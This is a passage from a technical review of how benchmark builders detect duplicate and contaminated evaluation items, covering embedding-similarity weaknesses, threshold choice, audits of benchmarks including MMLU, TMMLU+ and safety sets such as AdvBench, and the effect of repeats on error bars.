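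A minimum of four would break up a chain in which no item has more than two neighbours. It would also leave every isolated pair of duplicates ungrouped, so both copies would stay in the benchmark. For deduplication, a better safeguard is to require every pair in a group to pass the threshold, or to remove an item only if its similarity to the item that stays passes the threshold.

### What the score confuses

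Most false matches come from texts that share a topic and a sentence pattern but differ in a detail that changes the answer. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives examples from a system that splits sentences into separate factual claims and removes repeated ones. With the BGE-large encoder, "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" can score above 0.80. A claim that John Smith chaired a committee and a claim that he approved a resolution can score about 0.94. Real paraphrases of the form "X said Y" and "According to X, Y" score between about 0.93 and 0.95, so no threshold can separate them from the John Smith pair.

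Sentence embeddings also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, and the answers give ratios of 220 and 180. An encoder is correct if it places the question closer to the answer that fits. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and older types averaged 51%. For four-digit whole numbers, the average was no better than chance.

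This evidence about duplicates is indirect, because Deng and colleagues did not report how close the two answers were to each other. It suggests that a high similarity score is a poor guide to whether the numbers in two texts agree. That helps a builder who wants to find old templates with new numbers, but it produces false alarms for a builder who counts those as new questions.

Encoders also handle negation poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation the higher similarity score, and the ninth gave both 0.95. One of the eight scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94.

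That headline is an unusually bad case. In a larger test on sentence pairs with human ratings, the encoders placed a close paraphrase nearer to the original sentence than the negation was 77% of the time. For rougher paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negation was nearer 52% of the time. The similarity between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1. Cao concludes that topic and syntax affect these embeddings more than negation does. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all positions in the vector alike, and Cao improved the results by giving more weight to the positions that are sensitive to negation.

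In a long text, a negation can have almost no effect on the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a 44-word sentence about research grants with a copy that adds only the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. Exam questions often depend on a single negating word, such as "not" in "Which of these is not a mammal?"

Two problems can also share a story but ask for different quantities. One might end with "How many rolls are left?" (18) and the other with "How many rolls did the baker fill the trays with?" (48), while the rest of the text is identical. The studies of numbers and negation do not test this case directly, but like the other false matches, it combines a shared topic with a small change in wording.

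### What the score misses

The same emphasis on topic can make duplicates hard to detect. The questions about the baker's rolls and the school's pencils are solved by the same method but share almost no subject matter, so an encoder is unlikely to place them close together. Builders who count such pairs as duplicates cannot rely on a high similarity threshold to find them.

Long texts cause a different problem because encoders accept a limited number of tokens (512 for BERT), and software commonly cuts off the rest. If a question follows a long passage, the cut may remove it. Two items with the same passage but different questions would then get identical vectors and a similarity of 1. A real duplicate can also go undetected if several paragraphs of other text precede it on a web page.

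In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) measured how text length affects encoders, using Wikipedia texts of 16 to 8,192 characters. They altered words, characters, sentences and paragraphs, then checked whether each encoder could find the original. Most encoders did slightly worse on longer texts. The two exceptions were the only ones that could process text of any length. The small drop is only partly reassuring, because each altered text was a version of the whole original, and its opening was often enough to identify it. The opening is not enough to identify an evaluation item whose question comes at the end.

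One way to handle a long text is to split it into chunks and embed each one. Zhang and colleagues' RETSim encoder uses chunks of 512 characters and averages their vectors to compare whole texts. Keeping the chunk vectors separate is better for finding a short question inside a long document, because averaging mixes the question with the text around it.

Typing errors also lower the similarity score. The general-purpose encoders in the same test handled changes to words, sentences and paragraphs well, but handled changes to individual characters much worse. A misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar fragments, which give the encoder less information about its meaning.

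### Encoders for several languages

An encoder trained only on English may place the German version of the baker question far from the original. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, correct this with a teacher and a student. The teacher is an existing English encoder, M. The student, M̂, starts from a model that has already processed text in many languages. For each English sentence s and its translation t, training minimises

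(M(s) − M̂(s))² + (M(s) − M̂(t))².

The first term trains the student to reproduce the teacher's vector for the English sentence, and the second trains it to produce that same vector for the translation. The English and German questions should therefore have similar vectors, even though the teacher never processed any German.

The table compares this method with two alternatives. One starts from the same multilingual model, XLM-R, but is trained for similarity only in English. The other, LaBSE, is an encoder trained on six billion translation pairs. The first two result columns show average correlations with human similarity ratings, and the last shows the average F1 for finding translated sentences in large collections.

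| Encoder | Pairs in one language | Pairs in two languages | Finding translations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, English training only | 0.753 | 0.556 | 0.476 |
| XLM-R, trained to match the teacher | 0.820 | 0.779 | 0.857 |
| LaBSE | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.935 |

An encoder trained only on English compares sentences fairly well within another language but poorly across languages. Someone who tests it only on pairs of German sentences could therefore wrongly conclude that it will find German translations of English questions.

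LaBSE is best at finding exact translations but less good at rating pairs that are only similar. Reimers and Gurevych describe a German sentence that gives the dates and host city of the 2014 Youth Olympics and an English one that says only that China hosted them. Their student model gives this pair a high score, although it is not a translation. Contamination checks need to catch loose translations of test questions as well as exact ones, so the encoder with the best translation score may not be the best choice. The student model also copies the teacher's arrangement of English sentences, so it probably has the same trouble with numbers and negation.

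### Setting a threshold

A similarity of 0.8 means different things in different encoders. Cao looked at sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated between 0 and 0.2, meaning they had at most a topic in common. Most encoders scored these pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 encoders scored them between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 could therefore exclude nearly all unrelated pairs with one encoder but let many through with another.

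Tran and colleagues found a similar shift when they recomputed an embedding-based quality score on 35,200 examples with different encoders. On average, scores were 3.8 percentage points lower with MiniLM, a smaller encoder, than with BGE-large, and 5.3 points higher with E5. The correlations with BGE-large were 0.92 and 0.93, so the encoders largely agreed on the order of the examples but not on the scale. When Tran and colleagues replaced BGE-large with E5 inside their system, the share of outputs that passed the system's automatic checks fell from 90% to 45%, although the measured quality of the outputs stayed the same. They attribute the fall to the thresholds in those checks.

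The right similarity threshold also depends on the text being compared. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for one encoder on MMLU questions and 0.6 for the same encoder on HumanEval's programming tasks, where a second encoder needed 0.9. Their comparison of algebra and sociology showed that no single threshold suits every subject within MMLU. Length matters too, because two extra words barely change the vector of a 44-word sentence but could considerably change that of a six-word question.

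A relative score can reduce the differences in typical similarity between subjects. To search for translations, Reimers and Gurevych divided the cosine similarity of two sentences by the average similarity of each to its nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose two algebra questions have a similarity of 0.8 and an average similarity to their neighbours of 0.7, while two sociology questions have a similarity of 0.7 and an average of 0.35. The algebra pair scores 1.14 and the sociology pair 2.0, so the sociology pair ranks higher despite its lower raw similarity. Benchmark developers could apply the same correction to their items.

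Some builders choose a threshold by checking how the number of flagged items changes as they vary it. Tran and colleagues found that lowering theirs to 0.80 raised the share of claims flagged as repeats by 10 to 11 percentage points, while raising it to 0.95 missed real paraphrases. They chose 0.92 because the share changed little between 0.90 and 0.95. The exact threshold therefore makes little difference in that range, but this doesn't show that the flagged pairs are duplicates. The John Smith pair, at about 0.94, would still be flagged at 0.92.

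Labelling pairs by hand gives better evidence. The builder writes down what counts as a duplicate, scores all pairs with the chosen encoder, and draws a sample from each band of scores, because almost every pair in a simple random sample would be unrelated. People then label the sampled pairs without seeing the scores. The table shows invented results for a 1,000-item benchmark.

| Similarity | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs labelled | Duplicates among them | Estimated duplicates in the band |
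|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 120 | 40 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 600 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 3,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates add up to 170 duplicates. A threshold of 0.95 would give 95% precision but 22% recall. At 0.90, precision would be 69% and recall 65%. At 0.85, the program would flag all 170 duplicates, along with 590 pairs that are not duplicates. The lowest threshold may be worth the extra work if people review every flagged pair, but not if the program deletes items automatically.

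The recall figures are uncertain. None of the 60 labelled pairs in the lowest band were duplicates, but the true rate in that band could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean 150 more duplicates. Recall at a threshold of 0.90 would then be 34% instead of 65%. The other 495,740 pairs, all with similarities below 0.80, could contain still more duplicates.

The labels also need checking. Reimers and Gurevych examined 60 German-English pairs that their encoders had matched but the dataset listed as wrong, and judged 57 of them valid translations. Builders should also test the chosen threshold on labelled pairs they did not use to choose it, ideally for each subject separately, and repeat the process whenever they change the encoder.

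## Duplicates found inside and between benchmarks

Audits of published benchmarks have flagged anywhere from almost none to most of the items as duplicates. Much of this variation comes from differences in method. Some researchers compared tool descriptions, some compared question stems, and others compared questions joined to their answers, each with a different similarity measure and threshold.

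### Repeats within one benchmark

UltraTool, like BFCL, tests how models use software tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* compares the tool descriptions in both benchmarks with 2,766 descriptions from working tool servers in a public registry. It first removes exact repeats of a tool's name and description. It then measures cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors, which reflect shared words rather than meaning, and counts a tool as a near-duplicate if its similarity to any other tool in the collection reaches the threshold.

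| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates at 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 2,724 | 16.7% | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| UltraTool (English) | 14,084 | 85.6% | 2,032 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2,756 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Exact repeats are common partly by design, since a benchmark can offer the same tool in many tasks. The near-duplicates are more informative. In BFCL, 16.4 of the 16.7 points remain when only pairs from different tasks count, whereas the figure for real servers falls to zero when only pairs from different servers count. BFCL has only 1.8 distinct tools per task, against 14.2 per server, so excluding same-task pairs could hardly have changed its figure, which makes the comparison a little unfair to it. The audit shows that BFCL covers a narrower range of tools than its size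 suggests, but not how many test questions repeat, since two tasks with similar tools can require different things.

Removing exact repeats first can greatly change the results. An earlier version of the same audit removed them within each file but missed those across files, which inflated one of its figures by fourteen points.

Two audits of MMLU that used different methods give very different impressions of how much duplication it contains. One of them, *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), encoded the question stems with MiniLM and found each question's nearest neighbour within the benchmark. The median similarity was 0.641 and the 95th percentile was 0.985, so about one question in twenty had a neighbour with a nearly identical embedding. The 95th percentile was much lower for GSM8K (0.745) and for TruthfulQA (0.807), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

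Margalit and colleagues attribute the MMLU figure to near-identical items in overlapping subjects. However, they left out the answer options, so some of the high similarities may come from stems that many questions share.

The other audit removed nearly a third of MMLU. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planned to train models on some benchmark questions and use others as an unseen comparison group. Near-duplicates split between the two groups would have undermined the comparison, so the team joined each question to its correct answer and matched the resulting texts by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. They removed one question at random from each matching pair.

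| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Removed within the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 3,269 | 409 | 13% |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 10,042 | 1,416 | 14% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 14,042 | 4,423 | 31% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 16,113 | 7,386 | 46% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 5,197 | 2,568 | 49% |
| WinoGrande | Which noun fits a gap in a sentence | 40,398 | 21,944 | 54% |
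| Social-IQA | Everyday social situations | 33,410 | 29,756 | 89% |

Some of the removed items were plain repeats. PIQA has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". But the totals overstate the number of duplicates, because Bordt and colleagues wanted to be sure of catching every one. On some benchmarks, especially Social-IQA, this required a filter so strict that it also removed many questions that were merely similar.

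They also tested whether the filter had worked, which few audits do. A model trained heavily on the contaminated questions reached over 97% accuracy on them, but it scored 42.2% on 10,000 held-out questions, against 41.9% for a model that had seen none of the contaminated questions. Any remaining similarities between the two sets gave the first model no measurable help. The models were small, with at most 1.6 billion parameters in those trained from scratch, and a more capable model might have learned more from loosely related questions.

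Repeats also appear when language models write the questions. Margalit and colleagues asked 12 models for 35 questions each and kept all 420. One of the researchers read them all, merging questions only if they posed the same task with the same answer, and found 346 distinct tasks. Six models had independently produced the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five had asked for the capital of Australia. Redundancy was 38% in reasoning questions but only 2% in creative ones. Models seem to draw on the same small set of classic puzzles, so using more models may not add much variety.

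### Reprinted exam questions and their answer keys

Exam boards openly reuse questions. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 629,343 items from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations and dropped 265,736 as reprints of earlier ones. They matched questions by a fingerprint of the stem and the sorted option texts, so reprints with shuffled options still matched. They found 31,312 groups of duplicates this way across the 148 published subjects.

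Duplicate questions can reveal errors in an answer key, because the same question should have the same answer every time. The check must compare the text of the correct options, not their letters, because the options may be in a different order. Suppose one exam asks for the largest planet and lists Jupiter as option B, and a later exam lists it as option D. The official answers, B and D, are both right, but comparing letters would flag them as a conflict. It would also miss a real error if the later exam's official answer were B, because the letters would match.

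Huang and colleagues made this mistake themselves when they audited TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark that draws on largely the same exams. They compared answer letters within its 821 duplicate groups and found 322 apparent conflicts. When they compared the answer texts instead, only one conflict remained, a chemistry question with the answer 5 in one copy and 7 in the other. Deleting every group with conflicting letters would have removed 321 groups whose answers agreed.

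In their own collection, the text comparison flagged 27 of the 31,312 groups, and they looked into each one:

| Reason for the apparent conflict | Groups |
|---|---|
| The question refers to a figure, and the figures differ | 14 |
| The answers differ only in spacing or punctuation | 9 |
| The official answers really disagree | 2 |
| The exam board had rewritten the options | 1 |
| The question refers to a case description printed elsewhere | 1 |

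The nine formatting cases are a weakness of comparing text, and stricter normalisation would remove them. The 14 figure cases are a problem for deduplication itself. For example, two exams ask for the best diagnosis of "this electrocardiogram" but print different traces, and the answers are first-degree and third-degree heart block. A program that reads only the text treats them as one question. Huang and colleagues noticed these cases because the answers disagreed, so they would have missed any pair with different figures but the same answer.

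Duplicates inside a benchmark can also leak answers. In TMMLU+, 136 of the 20,160 test questions appear verbatim in the portions meant for training, validation or worked examples. Evaluators often put a few worked examples in the prompt before the test question, so one of those examples could be the test question itself, with its answer.

### Repeats between benchmarks

Benchmarks from unrelated sources share few near-identical questions. When Bordt and colleagues ran their filter across all seven benchmarks combined, it removed only 49 more questions, including 15 from MMLU and 13 from ARC-Easy. In one matching pair, the ARC-Easy question is about a toy boat that moves toward the shore because waves transfer energy, and the MMLU question is about what a wave transfers.

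Overlap is much greater when benchmarks share a source. Huang and colleagues dropped 2,948 questions that were already in TMMLU+. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings that researchers use to train and test automatic graders of image captions. They matched images by pixels and captions by exact text. Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the Polaris test entries, nearly always with the same ratings. Within any one collection, the overlap between training and test sets was at most 2.2%, so someone who checked each collection separately would have found little wrong.

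The overlap falls from 68.4% to 32% if each image-caption pair counts once, because Polaris stores each rating separately and the duplicated captions tended to have many ratings. Looser matching raised the large overlaps by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also found that the Spica and Nebula test sets consist largely of the same judgments, so a grader's scores on the two are not independent.

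Automatic flags between benchmarks need a human reader. Margalit and colleagues compared their 420 questions with MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, using an embedding similarity of 0.85, a TF-IDF similarity of 0.80 or a high edit-distance score as grounds for a flag. They got five flags:

- "What is the largest desert in the world?" appears verbatim in TruthfulQA.
- A question about the cause of the seasons matches one in MMLU with different wording.
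- Two puzzles about trains match the same GSM8K problem, which has other numbers and asks for a distance instead of a time.
- A question about who won the 2024 US presidential election matches one in TruthfulQA about the 2032 election, which is deliberately unanswerable.

Margalit and colleagues accept only the first as a real duplicate. Under the functional definition of Spiesberger and colleagues, the question about the seasons would probably count too, since learning the answer to one is enough to answer the other. Either way, most of the flags were false alarms. An earlier version of the program did far worse, raising seventeen MMLU flags instead of one, because its string-matching function ignored words that appeared in only one of the two texts.

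Average similarity across whole datasets is almost useless for finding duplicates. Hosseini and colleagues compared their 1,077 medical questions with random samples of the same size from three other datasets, averaged the similarity of all pairs, and concluded that there was little overlap. Each comparison covers about 1.16 million pairs. Even if every one of their questions had an exact copy in the other sample, only 1,077 pairs would be copies, and the average would rise by less than 0.001. The highest similarity for each question would be a much better measure. Sampling is also a problem, because one of the datasets has 51,000 questions, and a sample of 1,077 would miss about 98% of any copies in it.

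### Repeated requests in safety tests

Safety benchmarks often consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. AdvBench, a popular example written by a language model, has 520. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of these requests are for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, can therefore gain 4.6 percentage points on AdvBench by succeeding at this one request.

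Souly and colleagues responded by building a new set, StrongREJECT, with 313 requests. They checked that all the requests were distinct and included at least 50 in each of six categories. About 70% were new, and 10% came from AdvBench.

Distinct requests can also be concentrated in a few topics. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the requests from ten earlier datasets into 44 topics and found over three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. After removing duplicates and poor-quality requests, the researchers had too few left in many topics, so they wrote new ones until each topic had ten. Of the resulting 440 requests, 26 are identical to requests in the earlier datasets.

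*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a test set that combines requests from five safety benchmarks, including all of AdvBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. The sources total 1,973 requests, and removing those that appear in more than one benchmark left 1,946. This step was aimed at repeats between benchmarks, so most of AdvBench's 24 bomb requests probably remained. Merging them into one would have removed 23 requests, and only 27 were removed from the whole set.

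*REACT* (2026), a paper on steering a model's reasoning, reports only two identical requests between 273 StrongREJECT items and a pool drawn from SORRY-Bench. Exact matching likely undercounts the overlap because Xie and colleagues rewrote SORRY-Bench requests as instructions where necessary. It would miss a request that appears as a question in one set and an instruction in the other.

Tests of dangerous knowledge can also contain near-duplicates. *FUSE* (2026) compared 200 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and laboratory work, using Jaccard similarity on runs of eight characters. A threshold of 0.80 flagged 38 questions as redundant, leaving 162. All 38 came from ProtocolQA, whose 66 questions fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. No two questions were identical, so a search for exact copies would have found nothing. But questions that quote the same long protocol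 could exceed the threshold even if they ask for different things.

### The effect on the error bar

A short calculation shows how much precision repeats cost. Suppose that N items fall into groups of m, that the scores of any two items in the same group have correlation r, and that items in different groups are independent. If each score has variance σ², the variance of the total is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(m − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average score:

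Var = (σ²/N) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

With independent items the variance would be σ²/N. The benchmark is therefore only as precise as one with

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent items. This number is the effective sample size. It equals N if r is 0, and N/m, the number of groups, if r is 1.

For 1,000 items in groups of five with r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 1,000/4.2, or about 238. If the model answers 70% correctly, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval widens from about 67–73% to about 64–76%, so a lead of two or three points over another model may be due to chance.

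The hard part is knowing r, and similar wording is a poor guide to it. Miller published ordinary and clustered standard errors for three benchmarks with natural groups of questions. Solving the formula for r, with the average group size as m, gives rough estimates:

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Estimated r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
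| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H and DROP both ask several questions about each passage. In RACE-H, results on questions that share a passage are almost independent. The ten translations of each MGSM problem count as duplicates under most definitions, but results on them correlate less than results on different questions about the same DROP passage.

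Clustered standard errors, whose formula appears in the first section, are an alternative to deletion. The builder keeps all the items, labels the groups, and uses the scores to estimate how strongly results within each group are correlated. This is clearly better for MGSM, where keeping one language and deleting the other nine would raise the standard error from 1.62 to about 2.7 points, because the translations add some information. To compare two models, Miller applies the same correction to the difference between their scores on each item. He also recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of items.

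Wrongly grouping questions also does less harm than wrongly deleting them. If a program groups two unrelated questions, their scores will show little correlation and the standard error will barely change, but deleting one of them loses a question that the benchmark should have kept. A benchmark builder can therefore set a lower similarity threshold for grouping than for deletion. Duplicates that the program misses still make the standard error too small.

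Clustered standard errors make the error bar more accurate but don't change the score, so AdvBench's bomb requests would still count 24 times. To correct the weighting too, the builder can average the scores within each group and then average the group scores.

The effect can be large when groups differ in size, as they do in FUSE. If r is 0.8 within each group and all questions are about equally hard, keeping all 200 questions with equal weight gives the same precision as about 93 independent questions, because the largest groups dominate the score. Keeping only one question per group is equivalent to 162 independent questions, and averaging within groups first is equivalent to about 163. If r were only 0.1, keeping all 200 with equal weight would be equivalent to about 175, which is more precise than deletion.

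### Reasons to keep similar items

Some benchmark items are similar on purpose. *MADRA* (2025) introduces a safety test for household robots with 400 dangerous instructions and 400 harmless ones that resemble them. The instructions include "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" and "Put the ceramic bowl in the microwave", which share five of their seven distinct words (a Jaccard similarity of 0.71). A sentence encoder would probably place them very close together.

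Deleting either item would ruin this part of the test, because a robot that obeys every instruction would pass with only the ceramic bowl, and a robot that refuses every instruction would pass with only the metal one. Such minimal pairs measure whether a system responds to the detail that matters. A builder can score each pair as one item that is correct only if both answers are correct.

Other variants keep the meaning and change the form. Xie and colleagues made 20 versions of each of their 440 requests, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, ciphers and translations, for 8,800 additional prompts. Models' compliance rates varied considerably between versions, and removing semantic duplicates would have deleted the items needed to detect this. However, the 9,240 prompts, including the originals, are not independent, so an overall score still needs clustered standard errors. Separate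 scores for each kind of variant are more useful.

Deletion also changes the mix of topics, because repeats are seldom spread evenly. In the FUSE set, ProtocolQA supplies 66 of 200 questions (33%). After deduplication it would supply 28 of 162 (17%). A model that is unusually good at laboratory protocols would then score lower relative to other models, although it had not changed. The new mix may be better or worse, but the builder should choose it deliberately, as Xie and colleagues did when they refilled the topics that had lost questions.

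Whether repetition is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Hosseini and colleagues' medical questions, for example, came from real users. If many people ask the same question, it should count for more in a score of how well a model serves those people, but only once in a score of how broad the model's medical knowledge is.

Publishing the groups of duplicates lets readers decide whether to exclude them. Margalit and colleagues kept all 420 questions in their set and released the duplicate labels, so anyone can recompute the ranking on the 346 distinct tasks. *Cookie-Bench* merged similar queries but logged every merge, so an auditor can at least check them one by one.

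## Tests of the two methods on labelled pairs

Audits do not show how many duplicates a detector missed, so researchers also test detectors on labelled pairs. The best-known of these tests dates from 2023, and later ones address several of its weaknesses.

### Rewritten questions and random pairs

Yang and colleagues chose three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, sociology and US history. For each subject, they assembled 100 pairs in which one question was a version of the other, and 100 random pairs. The versions were unchanged copies, English paraphrases written by a language model, or Chinese translations. They then ran a 10-gram test and two sentence encoders, one trained on English and one multilingual, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. The table gives separate F1 scores for each kind of version.

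| Detector | Version | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram test | Copy | 0.926 | 1 | 0.816 |
| 10-gram test | English rewrite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10-gram test | Chinese translation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English encoder | Copy | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| English encoder | English rewrite | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| English encoder | Chinese translation | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Multilingual encoder | Copy | 0.939 | 1 | 0.990 |
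| Multilingual encoder | English rewrite | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Multilingual encoder | Chinese translation | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |

The 10-gram test found none of the rewrites or translations, partly because Yang and colleagues rejected rewrites that an overlap check could still detect. On plain copies, its F1 was 0.926 in algebra and 0.816 in US history. If it found all 100 copies in each subject, as it should, it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 100 random pairs in algebra and 45 in US history. Shared answer options such as "True, True" probably account for many of the false alarms in algebra.

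The English encoder handled rewrites well but found only about 10 of the 100 algebra translations, one in sociology and none in US history. The multilingual encoder found nearly all the translations. On English rewrites of US history questions, however, it scored 0.111, which means it found about six in 100. This low score is odd because the encoder scored 0.985 on Chinese translations of questions from the same subject, and Yang and colleagues offer no explanation. The encoder showed no such weakness in algebra or sociology.

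The same team built 200 pairs from HumanEval, the set of Python tasks. The rewrites in these pairs use different names, a different structure and sometimes a different algorithm, and are written in Python or another programming language. One of the two encoders came from CodeLlama, a model that Meta trained on code.

| Detector | Copy | Python rewrite | C version | JavaScript version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
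| 10-gram test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama encoder | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| English encoder | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |

Yang and colleagues compare these scores with 0.5, the F1 of random guessing. Flagging every pair is a tougher baseline, with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The CodeLlama encoder scored below this baseline across programming languages, and the English encoder scored only modestly above it.

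*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its open language models, describes a larger test without the screening step. NVIDIA took items from Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks an AI agent carries out at a command line, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It altered them in thirteen ways, from adding typing errors to translating them, which produced 14,063 items. For comparison, it added 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

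At thresholds that flagged none of the unaltered questions, n-gram overlap found about a quarter of the altered items, mainly copies and light edits, while embedding similarity found about half. The weakness of n-gram matching therefore does not come only from how the 2023 pairs were selected. However, NVIDIA required half of a question's n-grams to match. Accepting any single match would have found more altered items but produced more false alarms.

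### Thresholds and near misses

No single similarity threshold suits both algebra and sociology, because similarities between different questions are much higher in algebra. Yang and colleagues found this by plotting the similarities between different questions in the same MMLU subject.

Developers who work in a single field can adjust the threshold to suit it. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes raising the threshold to 0.8 for a cybersecurity model, because security texts share so much terminology that a lower threshold risked flagging general discussions of the subject.

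Random pairs make this problem look smaller than it is. The English encoder's score of 0.990 on algebra copies is consistent with two false alarms in 100 random pairs, but a real search compares each benchmark question with every training text. If a training set contained 10,000 algebra problems and the same error rate held, each benchmark question would get about 200 false matches. Real collections also contain problems that differ from a test question only in a number or a condition, and a sample of 100 random pairs is unlikely to include many of them.

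Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, built a test from such near misses. It used 1.67 million math problems from sixteen open collections for reinforcement learning, along with six math benchmarks. An earlier search had found 21,796 candidate pairs that shared n-grams or had a similarity of at least 0.80. Two reviewers labelled a sample of 594 pairs without seeing the scores. They agreed on 89%, and a third review settled the rest. A pair counted as a duplicate if the problems were the same or if the training text revealed the solution to the benchmark problem. Pairs that shared a template but had different numbers did not count.

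Xin used 448 pairs to choose a threshold and checked it on 146 held-out pairs from other collections and other benchmark questions. The percentages below are weighted so that the sample represents all the candidates.

| Rule | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 9% | 100% | 7% |
| N-gram overlap | 18% | 26% | 70% | 30% |
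| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% |
| Similarity of at least 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity of at least 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% |

Xin had decided in advance to adopt the lowest threshold with at least 90% precision on the first set, counting undecided pairs as errors, but no threshold reached that precision.

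The table makes embeddings look slightly worse than they are, because each similarity rule also flags everything that the n-gram rule flags. Raising the similarity threshold cannot remove the n-gram rule's false alarms, and at 0.98 on the second set the two rules give identical results. At 0.95 on that set, the n-gram rule accounts for more than 90% of the false alarms, so embeddings alone would have done much better. On the first set, though, Xin's counts imply that embeddings alone would have had a precision of at most about 59% at 0.95.

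A problem that wrongly matches one test question may correctly match another, so Xin also reviewed every candidate match for 80 training problems. At a threshold of 0.80, the rule removed 59 of the 80, 52 of them by mistake. How serious this is depends partly on the definition of a duplicate, because some of the 52 may be old templates with new numbers, which other researchers would want to remove or at least report.

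The recall figures cover only duplicates in the candidate pool. A pair needed a similarity of at least 0.80 or some n-gram overlap to enter the pool, so near-perfect recall at a threshold of 0.80 is almost guaranteed.

### Retrieving candidates for a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed using embeddings only to find candidates and leaving the decision to an LLM judge, a language model that reads both texts. Their procedure is as follows:

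1. Encode every test item and every training text.
2. For each test item, retrieve the k training texts with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Give each of these pairs to a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and ask whether one text is a rewrite of the other.
4. Record the pairs for which it answers yes.

On the 2023 pairs, this method scored 1 on copies, 0.94 to 0.97 on English rewrites of MMLU questions and 0.95 to 0.99 on Chinese translations. On HumanEval, it scored 0.995 for Python rewrites, 0.974 for C and 0.980 for JavaScript. The English encoder did slightly better on algebra and sociology rewrites, but each MMLU encoder failed almost completely on at least one kind of pair, while the judge never scored below 0.94. *Catch me if you can!*, an LMSYS blog post by the same team, announced a free version of the tool that lets users choose both the encoder and the judge.

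Retrieval reduces the pairs the judge must read to a manageable number. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and one training set that Yang and colleagues searched had 184,000 texts, which makes about 2.6 billion pairs. The judge reads 14,042 of them with k = 1 and 1.4 million with k = 100. Encoding also takes time, and Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 graphics processors to encode 260 GB of text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists expense and dependence on the chosen judge as the method's main limitations.

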